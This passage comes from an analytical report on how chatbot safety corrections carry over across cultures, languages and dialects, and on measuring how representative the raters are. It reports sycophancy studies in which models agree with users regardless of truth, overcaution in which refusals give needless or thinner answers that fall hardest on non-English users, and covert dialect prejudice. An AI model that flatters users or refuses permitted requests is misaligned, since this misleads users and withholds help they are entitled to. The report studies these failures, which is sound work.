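The experiment changed the prompts more than the judgements. People wrote the original prompts, but a language model produced variations of them, two models wrote the replies, and GPT-4 chose the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 also graded the results. Native speakers who checked a sample found that training reduced harmful replies from 57% to 31%, while GPT-4 found a reduction from 31% to 14%. The correction therefore worked by native speakers' standards, but GPT-4's scores understated the remaining harm by more than half. All six tested languages were also in the training data, so the study did not test whether the correction carries over to communities that the data leave out.

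*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design for 11 cultures, each defined by a language. Seven of the nine models tested gave harmful replies more often to questions about a specific culture than to general ones. Mistral 7B gave harmful replies to 72% of the culture-specific questions. DPO lowered this rate to 39%, and ORPO, a related method that adds an extra penalty for rejected replies, lowered it to 2%. When the small model Phi was trained on the same data, DPO raised the rate from 36% to 56%, while ORPO lowered it to 2%. A failure after training on culture-specific data may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the data.

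Again, models supplied most of the judgements. Students from each culture checked the test questions, but Llama models wrote the preferred answers, Mistral wrote the harmful ones, and GPT-4 chose between answers when both were safe. Mistral's large improvement is less impressive because it was trained to avoid harmful answers it had written itself. All 11 cultures were in the training data.

### Rewarding a country's usual answer

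Zhao, Li and colleagues (*CultureRL*, 2026) used survey answers instead of raters. They selected 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answer differed between countries, and turned each country's answer into a statement of its norm. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on 500 questions for each of nine countries, including Iraq, Brazil and the United States. GPT-4o-mini set the reward for each reply, giving +1 if the reply supported one of the country's relevant norms, −1 if it contradicted any of them and 0 if it was evasive or unrelated.

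Training one model on all nine countries raised its average similarity to their survey answers from 72 to 83, on a scale where 100 means identical answers. Training a separate model for each country raised the average to 80. These figures partly measure how well the model learned what it was taught, because the training norms and the test come from the same survey. Classifying offensive and biased text in the countries' languages is a more independent test, and the average score on it rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. But all nine countries were in the training data, so these results don't show whether the gains carry over to other countries. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by leaving out one country at a time, but they reported no such test.

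### Stereotypes and minorities within a country

One objection to CultureRL is that local data may teach a model to impose a majority's views. Suppose 60% of a country's people think that adults must always support their parents, and 40% disagree. A model that expressed these opinions in proportion would receive an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while one that always sided with the majority would receive 1. The reward therefore favours a model that never expresses the minority's view.

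One of Zhao and colleagues' own examples shows how this could hurt someone. A user asked whether people who have cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms said yes and appealed to the importance of family in Iraq. A model given ordinary fine-tuning wrote a longer reply that acknowledged the conflict. The researchers prefer the first reply as closer to Iraqi values, but a person who has fled an abusive father might be better served by the second. GPT-4o was given the country's norms when it compared such replies, so an answer that ignored a dissenting minority could easily win.

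Stereotypes are a related risk. Guo and colleagues found overgeneralisations in existing cultural datasets, such as a claim about when Chinese people usually drink soup, which is partly why they asked native speakers to write new questions. But those speakers looked for ideas in social media posts about culture shock. Such posts emphasise what surprises travellers, so they may exaggerate differences between countries.

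Finer categories can help with some of this. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEWORLD*, compiled norms and laws for 50 countries and for 493 regions and ethnic groups within them. West Bengal, for example, allows cow slaughter, which much of India bans. Yin and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to mention a norm when it was relevant. Their test also included harmless questions, to catch needless warnings, and questions that a model should decline because they would impose one group's rules on another. Human judges from nine countries preferred the trained model's replies to competing models' by a margin of nearly 20%. But GPT-4-turbo had proposed the norms before local people checked them, so the checkers could remove false norms but were less likely to add ones the model had never learned. The training and test questions also came from the same collection of norms,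 so the experiment did not test the model on countries absent from its training.

Leaving out local data doesn't protect minorities either. An outsider might not recognise the question about the Badjao as an attack on them, and a correction built only on American examples might miss it. Developers can expose local prejudice by asking local people, including members of minorities, which replies would harm someone. If they ask only what most people believe and reward agreement, they teach the chatbot to repeat that prejudice. They can also train a chatbot to report a norm without endorsing it, for example by telling the estranged user that many Iraqi families would expect payment and then discussing the user's own situation.

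## Tests of released models across countries, languages and dialects

Researchers who train their own models know what data they used, but few people use those models. Tests of released chatbots show how they respond to users in different places, although the companies that make them seldom disclose the training data.

### When English is the weak point

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that chatbots' safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages than in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a less consistent pattern. They sent 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They varied the randomness of the models' replies, giving 61 configurations in total, and sent every request ten times to each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies and agreed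 with human graders on 93% to 97% of a sample.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, unsafe replies were most frequent in English. Sixteen of these were versions of xAI's Grok, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude, so the 22 amount to far fewer independent cases. The Grok versions gave unsafe replies to 22% of English requests and 12% of Bengali ones. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so any differences between languages were likely to be small.

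Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another set of requests and again found 22 such configurations, this time out of 53. But the list had eight fewer Grok versions and eight more GPT versions. Weakness in English therefore seems to depend on the requests as well as the model.

A raw failure rate doesn't separate the effects of the model, the request and the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners look for questions that are harder for one group of pupils than for another group of equal ability. The method estimates four main quantities. θ is how robust a chatbot's safeguards are overall, β is how hard a request is to handle safely in English, γ is how much harder requests in general become in another language, and τ is any extra difficulty of one particular request in that language. In simplified form,

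P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β − γ − τ))

The full version adds a term for each chatbot's strengths and weaknesses in each language, and a weight for how well each request distinguishes safer chatbots from less safe ones.

If θ is 2 and β is 0.5, the chance of a safe reply in English is 82%. In a language with a γ of 0.3, the chance falls to 77% for a typical request and to 55% for a request with a τ of 1. A developer could address a high γ by improving the chatbot's safeguards in that language generally, but a high τ means the developer should examine that particular request.

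High values of τ were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and more common for requests about theft and weapons than for requests about discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though serious mistakes, such as translating "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", produced some of the extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had extreme values despite perfect translations. They found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American agency or wording that seemed less threatening in their language. This sample is too small to show how often culture is the cause, and the other 18 cases remain unexplained.

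### Misuse and local taboos in ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests local harms and taboos that translated requests leave out. It has separate cases for ten countries, in one local language per country. Of the 5,500 cases, 4,500 are requests for help with something harmful, such as fraud involving jeonse, a South Korean system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. The other 1,000 are innocent requests with a culturally sensitive detail. For example, a Turkish user mentions in passing a plan to throw bread away, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. Language models drafted the cases, and two native speakers per country made the final selection.

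The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply and the percentage of sensitive details that the chatbot pointed out, averaged over the ten countries.

| Model | Harmful replies | Sensitive details recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
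| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

The rates of harmful replies are much higher than in ordinary use because Choi and colleagues kept only requests that had already drawn harmful replies from other models. GPT-5.2 graded the replies and agreed with human graders in 83% of the misuse cases and 88% of the cultural ones.

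Across all ten models, those that resisted misuse better also tended to recognise more sensitive details (a correlation of −0.74 between harmful replies and recognition). Among the seven closed models, the correlation was only −0.27 and could easily be due to chance, though seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised three times as many sensitive details as Grok 4.20 but also gave more harmful replies, so a developer can't infer one score from the other.

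On average, the models did best on the American cases, with 35% of replies harmful and 70% of sensitive details recognised. Harmful replies were most frequent in the United Arab Emirates (57%) and South Korea (53%), though South Korea also had the second-highest recognition rate (60%). Recognition was lowest in India (38%) and Türkiye (39%). Some of these gaps may reflect differences in difficulty, because each country had its own cases.

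Grok 4.20 gave harmful replies to 3% of the American requests and 48% of the Spanish ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in other Grok models, which were weakest in English. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and requests, but they show that one test can't establish how a company's chatbots behave in English compared with other languages.

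### Replies that are safe because they miss the point

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for particular countries, such as CroissantLLM for France and Kumru for Türkiye. Some had low rates of harmful replies, but many of their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Across these models, the rates of harmful and irrelevant replies had a correlation of −0.81.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because a reply can't be both harmful and irrelevant. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and offer more direct evidence. Seven of the local models gave harmful replies to fewer than 35% of requests, and four of those seven gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. CroissantLLM gave harmful replies to only 8% of requests, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test.

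Suppose that model A answers 100 harmful requests with 10 harmful replies, 30 refusals and 60 irrelevant replies, while model B gives 20 harmful replies and 80 refusals. Excluding irrelevant replies, 25% of A's replies are harmful, compared with 20% of B's, although A looks twice as safe when all replies are counted. If A's developer improves the model's language skills but not its safeguards, A's overall rate of harmful replies could more than double.

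Non-engagement does not fully explain why Grok gave unsafe replies more often in English than in the low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues had a model check whether Grok's safe replies came from failing to understand the request, and only about 2% did. After they corrected for this, Grok's unsafe rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English.

Most local models recognised fewer than 15% of the sensitive details, and several recognised none, even when Choi and colleagues counted only relevant replies. Training on a country's language is therefore not enough to make a chatbot notice the country's taboos. But many of these models were much smaller than the global ones, so the comparison doesn't show how a large model trained on the same local data would perform.

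### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users regardless of whether they are right. The tests covered 38 languages, including five "zero-shot" languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train chatbots to follow instructions. Free replies are difficult to grade in languages that a model writes badly, so the researchers wrote two fixed replies to each statement of opinion, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They then checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agreeing reply was more probable.

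| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that models become more sycophantic in languages with less data. The models' preference for the disagreeing reply clearly weakens in these languages, but most of the high rates of agreement are close to 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random. In a language such as Khmer, those models may be unable to tell the two replies apart rather than flattering the user.

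On dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, several models chose the reply that agreed with the user more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. That is too often to be random choice, but a general preference for replies that repeat the user's words might explain it. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large for dangerous topics as for neutral ones such as entertainment (20 points versus 18 in Qwen2.5, for example).

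Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in the high-resource group, but its agreement rate rose to 57% in the zero-shot languages. Its developers' work on Indian languages did not carry over to Khmer, although two fixed replies can't show how the model would behave in a real conversation.

### Local facts in ordinary requests

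Chatbots often have cultural knowledge that they don't use. When Choi and colleagues asked short questions directly about a planned action, such as throwing bread away, the ten global models recognised the problem in 83% of cases. When the same action was a minor detail in a longer request, they recognised it in 50%. All ten models did worse on the longer requests. A quiz about customs would therefore overestimate how often a chatbot warns a user who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In a third of the cases, the problem is attention more than missing facts, so adding facts to the training data might not help much.

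In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) tried to separate the effect of local content from that of language. They adapted three English tests to Urdu and to life in Pakistan. Most items needed only translation. In others, annotators replaced American details with Pakistani ones, such as "John" with "Ali" and American driving rules with local ones. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether a model's answer was better than a reference answer in the same language. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's win rate was in Urdu than in English.

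| Model | Translated items | Locally adapted items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

The drop on translated items roughly measures the effect of language, and the last column estimates the further drop due to local content. For Llama, this further drop is larger than the one due to language, but for GPT-4o-mini it is almost zero. With only 335 adapted items, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

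Hashmat and colleagues also report that, on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini answered truthfully 88% of the time in English and 74% of the time in Urdu.

Their result on harmful content is less convincing. The share of unsafe replies rose from 74% in English to 89% in Urdu, which they interpret as a failure of chatbots' safeguards. However, they seem to have translated, adapted and scored replies already in the dataset instead of collecting new ones from chatbots. If so, the rise reflects how the text was adapted or how the grading program scored it, not how a chatbot would answer someone in Lahore. The program agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of Urdu items, compared with 92% in English, so its errors alone may not explain the whole increase.

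### The cost of caution

Caution also has a cost, which can differ between languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with altered copies that no longer had the usual tendency to refuse. The test prompts looked risky but were harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. GPT-5-mini compared the two replies to each prompt and judged which was more helpful. For a language L,

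Safety Cost(L) = P(the altered copy's reply is more helpful than the original's, in L)

A figure of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful. The researchers also measured protection, which is the copy's rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests minus the original model's, in percentage points. The table compares English with the average for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other languages | Protection, English | Protection, other languages |
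|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | 72.1 | 69.5 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the penalty is consistently higher for people who don't use English. Their figures support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5. In Llama, the average difference was under one point, and in Qwen3 the penalty was higher in English.

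"Cost" is also a misleading word for some of these results. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the average was below 50% in every language, so the judge usually found the original model more helpful than the copy without refusals. Speakers of the other languages benefited less from the original than English speakers did, but on average they were not worse off with it.

Yoon and colleagues describe a "double penalty" for languages that have a higher cost and less protection than English, and they place most of the non-English languages in this group. But in their tables, nine of the 20 combinations of model and language fit the description (four in Gemma, three in Llama and two in Qwen2.5), and none of these combines a large loss of protection with a large extra cost. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the differences in cost are large, but protection is only 1 to 3 points lower than in English, or a few prompts out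 of 315. In Llama, protection is 4 to 6 points lower, but the cost is at most 5 points higher.

Yoon and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3's lower cost in other languages. They think its safeguards fail to engage outside English, but their own measurements don't fit this well. In the five other languages, an average of about 77% of the copy's replies were unsafe, compared with 7% of the original's, almost the same reduction as in English.

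The gaps in Gemma and Qwen2.5 passed several checks. When the researchers compared only replies of similar length, the gap shrank from 19 to 13 points in Gemma and from 11 to 8 in Qwen2.5. On requests that didn't look risky, the gap fell to 6 points in Gemma and disappeared in Qwen2.5, so most of it seems to involve the models' caution. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge 88% to 93% of the time when both picked a winner.

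Refusals explained most of the gap between the two versions on the prompts closest to being harmful. On the other prompts, refusal rates hardly differed, and the judge most often preferred a reply because it contained more usable detail or covered more points. A user who gets a polite but thin answer in Thai can't tell that the chatbot would have written more in English, and a test that counted only refusals would also miss the difference.

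### Refusing questions about values

A refusal can also hide what a model has learned about a population. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 models' answers to survey questions with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The paper marks 29 of the 864 questions as sensitive, including some about homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models trained to follow instructions refused 24% of the sensitive questions and 12% of the most innocuous ones.

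For each refusal, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible answers just beforehand. They scored how close these came to the country's average answer, with 1 for a perfect match. On sensitive questions, the average score was 0.718 when a model refused and 0.690 when it answered. The researchers call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model contains a fairly accurate picture of local opinion but its safety training keeps it from expressing it.

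The difference is small, and models refused some questions more often than others. If opinion is easier to predict on those questions, the scores would differ even without a veto. When the researchers extended the sensitive set to 222 questions, the average difference did not hold up. They argue that the effect is limited to the few topics that safety training targets directly. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

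Comparing training stages gives stronger evidence about where the refusals come from. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's refusal rate on the sensitive questions from 9% after fine-tuning to 19%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 36%. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the answers the model did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

Besides refusing some questions, models readily gave answers about gender equality that differed considerably from local opinion. Zahraei and colleagues put nine of the 29 questions in this category and classed 11 as cases of suppression. Making a model less reluctant to answer would help only with those 11.

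Accuracy on sensitive topics also varied within the region, from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine, which also had the highest refusal rate (35%). When asked in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 67% of the questions, compared with 47% in English. A test that treats Arabic speakers as one population would miss these differences between countries.

Whether these refusals are faults depends on the chatbot's purpose. A researcher who asks what Jordanians think about divorce needs an answer, but a developer may reasonably want the chatbot to decline when someone asks for its own opinion on whether a husband may hit his wife, whatever most survey respondents think.

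### Dialects and social groups

Some gaps appear within a single country and language. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues had language models judge people from texts written in African American English or standard American English, none of which mentioned race. The models matched people who wrote in African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death. When asked openly about Black people, models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions than earlier models had, but their judgements of people who wrote in the dialect did not improve in the same way.

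Feedback training had reduced open prejudice but not covert prejudice, probably because raters can easily spot an insult to Black people, while an unfair judgement of someone who writes in dialect looks harmless unless raters also see how the model judges the same content in standard English. The most advanced model in that study was GPT-4, so the results do not describe the chatbots of late 2026. They still show why a correction needs testing on different ways of writing as well as on different questions.

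In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang compared open models before and after alignment training. The training created disparities in performance between varieties of English but improved the models' abilities in several other languages. A correction based largely on English can therefore help speakers of another language while serving some English speakers less well than others.

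*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English and Portuguese with requests for hateful text about 16 groups. A single model's refusal rate differed by up to 42% depending on the group. Models generally refused most often when the target was Black people and least often when it was disabled people, and the ranking of groups was similar in both languages.

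This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models which refuse one kind of harmful request also tend to refuse others, because that finding concerns how models rank against one another. Suppose one model declines 90% of requests for insults aimed at Black people and 60% of those aimed at disabled people, while another declines 50% and 20%. The first model is safer for both groups, but both models protect disabled people less than Black people.

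Brito and colleagues also tested whether protection could carry over to a group missing from the correction data. They used DPO to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on examples about other groups but none about Native Americans. On requests aimed at Native Americans, the share of safe replies rose from 32% to 73%. This suggests that a correction doesn't need examples about every group, at least for open hatred, which most people condemn. However, the test included no harmless requests, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse innocent questions about Native Americans.

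### One gap, several possible causes

Suppose a released chatbot gives harmful replies to 4% of requests in English and 10% in Swahili. Its developer may have used too few Swahili examples when correcting the model's behaviour, or the model may have learned too little Swahili in pretraining to recognise the requests. The translations may be faulty, or the grader may misread Swahili replies. The company may also have chosen different rules for different markets. Any of these could produce the same two percentages, and an outsider who can't see or change the training data can't tell which explanation is right.

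Equal scores don't clear the data either, since needless refusals and misunderstandings can hide a gap.

Studying more languages narrows the possible explanations but leaves several open. Shah and colleagues found that in some models, agreement rose with the number of pieces the model splits each word into, and they describe Sarvam-M's results as causal evidence that this splitting matters. But Sarvam-M's developers had adapted both the splitting and the training data to Indian languages. Languages that models split into many pieces also tend to have little training text, so either could be the cause. XL-SafetyBench uses only one language per country, so a low score for India could come from the models' weak Hindi or from their limited knowledge of India.

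Comparing a model with a less cautious version of itself gives better evidence about the cause. Yoon and colleagues' tests of such copies show that the difference in helpfulness is linked to the models' caution, and the Olmo results show at which stage refusals increased. Neither comparison shows whether different examples or raters would have changed the result.

Yoon and colleagues ran one experiment in which they controlled the training data. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then gave one version 20,000 ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The Safety Cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety data reduced helpfulness more in English than it did on average in the other four languages, so such data may not explain why Gemma's Safety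 Cost was higher in languages other than English.

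## How to measure representativeness and carry-over

A developer who controls the training data can test why a correction works less well for some people than for others. The developer must first decide whom the chatbot should serve and which behaviour to correct, because those decisions determine which attributes of the raters matter. The developer can then check the pool of raters for coverage and balance, check the precision in its smallest group, and test the correction in every group.

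A hypothetical developer wants to stop a chatbot from demeaning its users and has recruited 1,000 raters to judge its replies. The target population has four equally large groups, A to D. Recruitment was easiest in A, so the pool has 700 raters from A, 150 from B, 100 from C and 50 from D.

### Choosing the population and the attributes

"Arabic speakers" is too vague to define a target population. It could mean everyone who speaks Arabic, the chatbot's current users or the people its answers affect, and each group's share depends on which is meant. Current users are the easiest to count, but they exclude people who tried the chatbot in their own dialect, got poor answers and gave up, so a pool matched to current users would leave those people out too.

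The behaviour determines which attributes to record. Dialect and ethnicity matter for insults, while religion and the local health system may matter more for advice about pregnancy. The developer should choose the attributes before looking at the data, because the choice can make the same sample look excellent or poor. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scored Global Dialogues, a survey of about 1,000 people per wave on attitudes to AI, by how closely its participants matched the world's population. On a scale from 0 to 1, the survey averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent, 0.60 for country and 0.34 for country, gender and age combined.

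The lowest score is partly due to the large number of categories. Combining country, gender and age gives 2,699 of them, so even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 people would score only 0.79. Each attribute the developer adds multiplies the number of categories and leaves fewer raters in each.

Developers also have to choose between recording a rater's country and asking about the rater's culture. None of the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined let raters describe their own culture, and only two recorded all three of country of birth, country of residence and nationality. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording country of birth or of longest residence. If developers used current residence, a student who had just moved from Lagos to London would count as British. If they used nationality, people with several might report whichever earns them the most on paid online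 work sites.

A country label can still mislead if, for example, the developer treats a Kurdish rater in Istanbul as typical of Türkiye. The rater's self-description would be more informative, but it might be "Kurdish", "Muslim" or "from Istanbul", depending on how the developer worded the question. Census figures rarely use such categories, so the developer would have no target shares. It makes sense to collect both, using country to check the pool's balance and self-description to look for disagreement within a country.

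### Coverage and balance

Coverage is the share of target groups with at least one rater. The invented pool covers all four groups. Hadfield and Konya use a similar score, but count only groups large enough that a proportional sample would be expected to include at least one member.

Balance compares each group's share of the pool, q(g), with its share of the target population, t(g). Hadfield and Konya use the total variation distance:

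distance = ½ × sum of |q(g) − t(g)|

| Group | Raters | Share of pool | Target share | Gap in points | Weight, t(g)/q(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70% | 25% | 45 | 0.36 |
| B | 150 | 15% | 25% | 10 | 1.67 |
| C | 100 | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| D | 50 | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5 |

The gaps add up to 90 points, so the distance is 0.45. To match the target, the developer would have to replace 45% of the raters, all from A, with people from the other groups. Hadfield and Konya subtract the distance from 1 so that higher is better, which gives this pool a score of 0.55.

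### What reweighting costs

The developer could keep the pool and give each rater the weight in the last column. A rater from D would then count 14 times as much as one from A. The weighted average would reflect the four groups equally, but it would depend heavily on 50 people.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision. If N is the number of raters, group g's average rating comes from N × q(g) people. Assume that ratings vary equally within every group, with variance s². The chance error in the group's average then has a variance of s² / (N × q(g)). The overall average multiplies each group's average by t(g), which multiplies the variance by t(g)², so its total variance is

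(s² / N) × sum of t(g)² / q(g)

A simple random sample of n people has a variance of s² / n. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = N / sum of t(g)² / q(g)

For the invented pool, the sum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.63 + 1.25, or about 2.38, and 1,000 / 2.38 is about 420. The weighted ratings of 1,000 people are therefore about as precise as those of 420 people drawn at random from the target population.

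More than half of the sum comes from D, so new raters help far more there. Recruiting 100 more people from A would raise the effective sample size from 420 to 422, while recruiting 100 more from D would raise it to 646.

Distance and effective sample size can rank datasets differently. Hadfield and Konya found that the World Values Survey matched the world's population less well than Global Dialogues did, because it covered fewer countries. The survey's average score for country, gender and age was only 0.20. But its waves averaged about 57,600 people, which left an effective sample of about 5,700, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues. The 189 figure is especially low because Hadfield and Konya's formula also drops participants who match no category in the population data.

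Each of the four pools in the next table has 1,000 raters and a distance of 0.45. The last column gives the margin of error when half of the smallest group's raters call a reply harmful.

| Raters from A, B, C and D | Groups covered | Effective sample size | Margin in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 4 | 509 | 10 points |
| 700, 150, 100, 50 | 4 | 420 | 14 points |
| 700, 250, 40, 10 | 4 | 123 | 31 points |
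| 700, 200, 100, 0 | 3 | 548, for A to C only | no estimate |

The pool with nobody from D has the highest effective sample size, because the calculation includes only the groups present. A developer who reported only that number would appear to gain precision by leaving a group out.

Weighting cannot make up for the absence of group D, because the formula for its weight would divide 25% by zero and there are no ratings to apply a weight to. If an average of 30% of raters in A, B and C call a reply harmful, the figure for the whole target population could be anywhere from 22.5%, if nobody in D agrees, to 47.5%, if everybody does. More raters from A would not narrow that range. Giving A, B and C equal weight assumes that D would answer like their average.

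Even a perfectly balanced pool can be unrepresentative within its groups. If all 250 of D's raters were English-speaking graduates from the capital, the distance would still be zero. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge this limit, since their index describes who is in the sample but not how they got there.

### Precision in the smallest group

For a share r among n randomly chosen raters, the usual 95% margin of error is

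margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If 25 of D's 50 raters call a reply harmful, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true share in D probably lies between 36% and 64%. The developer can't tell whether most people in D find the reply harmful. In A, with 700 raters, the margin would be under 4 points. Reducing D's margin to 5 points would take about 384 raters from D.

This calculation assumes that all 50 people rated the same reply. If the developer has 4,000 replies and each person rates 40 of them, D supplies an average of one rating for every two replies. Those 2,000 ratings come from only 50 people, so the developer needs a multilevel model to analyse them. To detect replies that only one group finds harmful, the developer may do better to have fewer replies rated, with many ratings for each.

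In this example, each group has the same share of the target population, so a proportional sample would also be an equal one. Usually the groups differ in size, and the developer has to choose between a proportional sample and an equal one. Suppose the groups make up 60%, 25%, 13% and 2% of the target population. Hadfield and Konya suggest a compromise in which each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population.

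| How the developer divides 1,000 raters | Raters in the smallest group | Margin in that group | Effective sample size for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 20 | 22 points | 1,000 |
| By square root | 80 | 11 points | 880 |
| Equally | 250 | 6 points | 568 |

Proportional shares give the best overall average but can hide serious harm to the smallest group. Even if everyone in that group objected to a reply, the overall objection rate would rise by only 2 percentage points. Equal shares reveal the objection, but an unweighted average would then give 2% of the population a quarter of the influence. A developer who wants to find failures should lean towards equal shares, report each group separately and use weights only for the overall figure.

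### The carry-over ratio

A representative pool doesn't guarantee a correction that works for everyone, so the developer also has to test the corrected chatbot. The clearest test leaves D out of the correction data. For example, the developer could train the chatbot on the ratings from A alone and test it with prompts from both groups before and after training.

| Group | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Fall |
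|---|---|---|---|
| A (source population) | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| D (target population) | 40% | 26% | 14 points |

The carry-over ratio is the fall in the target population divided by the fall in the source population. Here it is 14 / 35, so 40% of the effect carried over.

With 200 independent prompts per condition, the margin for the 14-point fall is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 200) = 0.09

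or about 9 points. The true fall probably lies between 5 and 23 points, so the correction almost certainly helped D, but by an uncertain amount. The ratio is vaguer still, ranging from about 13% to 67% once the uncertainty in A's results is included. Halving the margins would take four times as many prompts. Reusing the same 200 prompts before and after training usually helps too, because a comparison within each prompt removes the differences in difficulty.

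Running each prompt several times reduces the randomness in each result, but 20 prompts run ten times each are no substitute for 200 different prompts. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the main pattern they had built into the data accounted for 24% of the variation in results after one run per prompt and 73% after ten. They also found that real chatbots' replies to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in those languages, where developers also have the least other evidence.

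The ratio can mislead when the two populations start from different rates. In Neuwinger and colleagues' training of Olmo, the ratio for languages absent from training was only 55% because harmful replies were less common in those languages before training. After training, the rate was almost the same as in the training languages. A fall from 70% to 35% in D would give the invented correction a ratio of 100% but still leave more than a third of the replies harmful. Developers should report the rates before and after training alongside the ratio, and omit the ratio when the fall in the source population is close to zero.

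A low ratio shows that the correction carried over poorly, but not that broader data would help. To test that, the developer would have to rebuild the correction with the same number of raters and ratings, spread evenly over the four groups. If harmful replies in D then fell to 16% instead of 26%, the 10-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin covers only the choice of prompts. Different raters or another training run might also change the result, so the developer should repeat the comparison with new raters and new training runs.

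Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a correction works equally well in 20 groups and the developer compares each with the known average using a 95% margin, about one group will appear different by chance. Retesting that group with new prompts can show whether the gap is real.

### Adding needless refusals

A chatbot that refused every request would reduce harmful replies from 40% to zero in both groups and get a carry-over ratio of 100%. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. For a chatbot that demeans people, the harmful prompt might be a request for an insulting joke about a named colleague, and the harmless one a request for help understanding an insult in a novel.

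Suppose the chatbot refused 5% of harmless prompts in both groups before the correction, and 6% in A and 30% in D afterwards. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per group, total failures (harmful replies plus refusals of harmless prompts) fall from 90 to 22 in A but rise from 90 to 112 in D. By this count, the correction made the chatbot worse for D, even though 40% of the reduction in harmful replies carried over.

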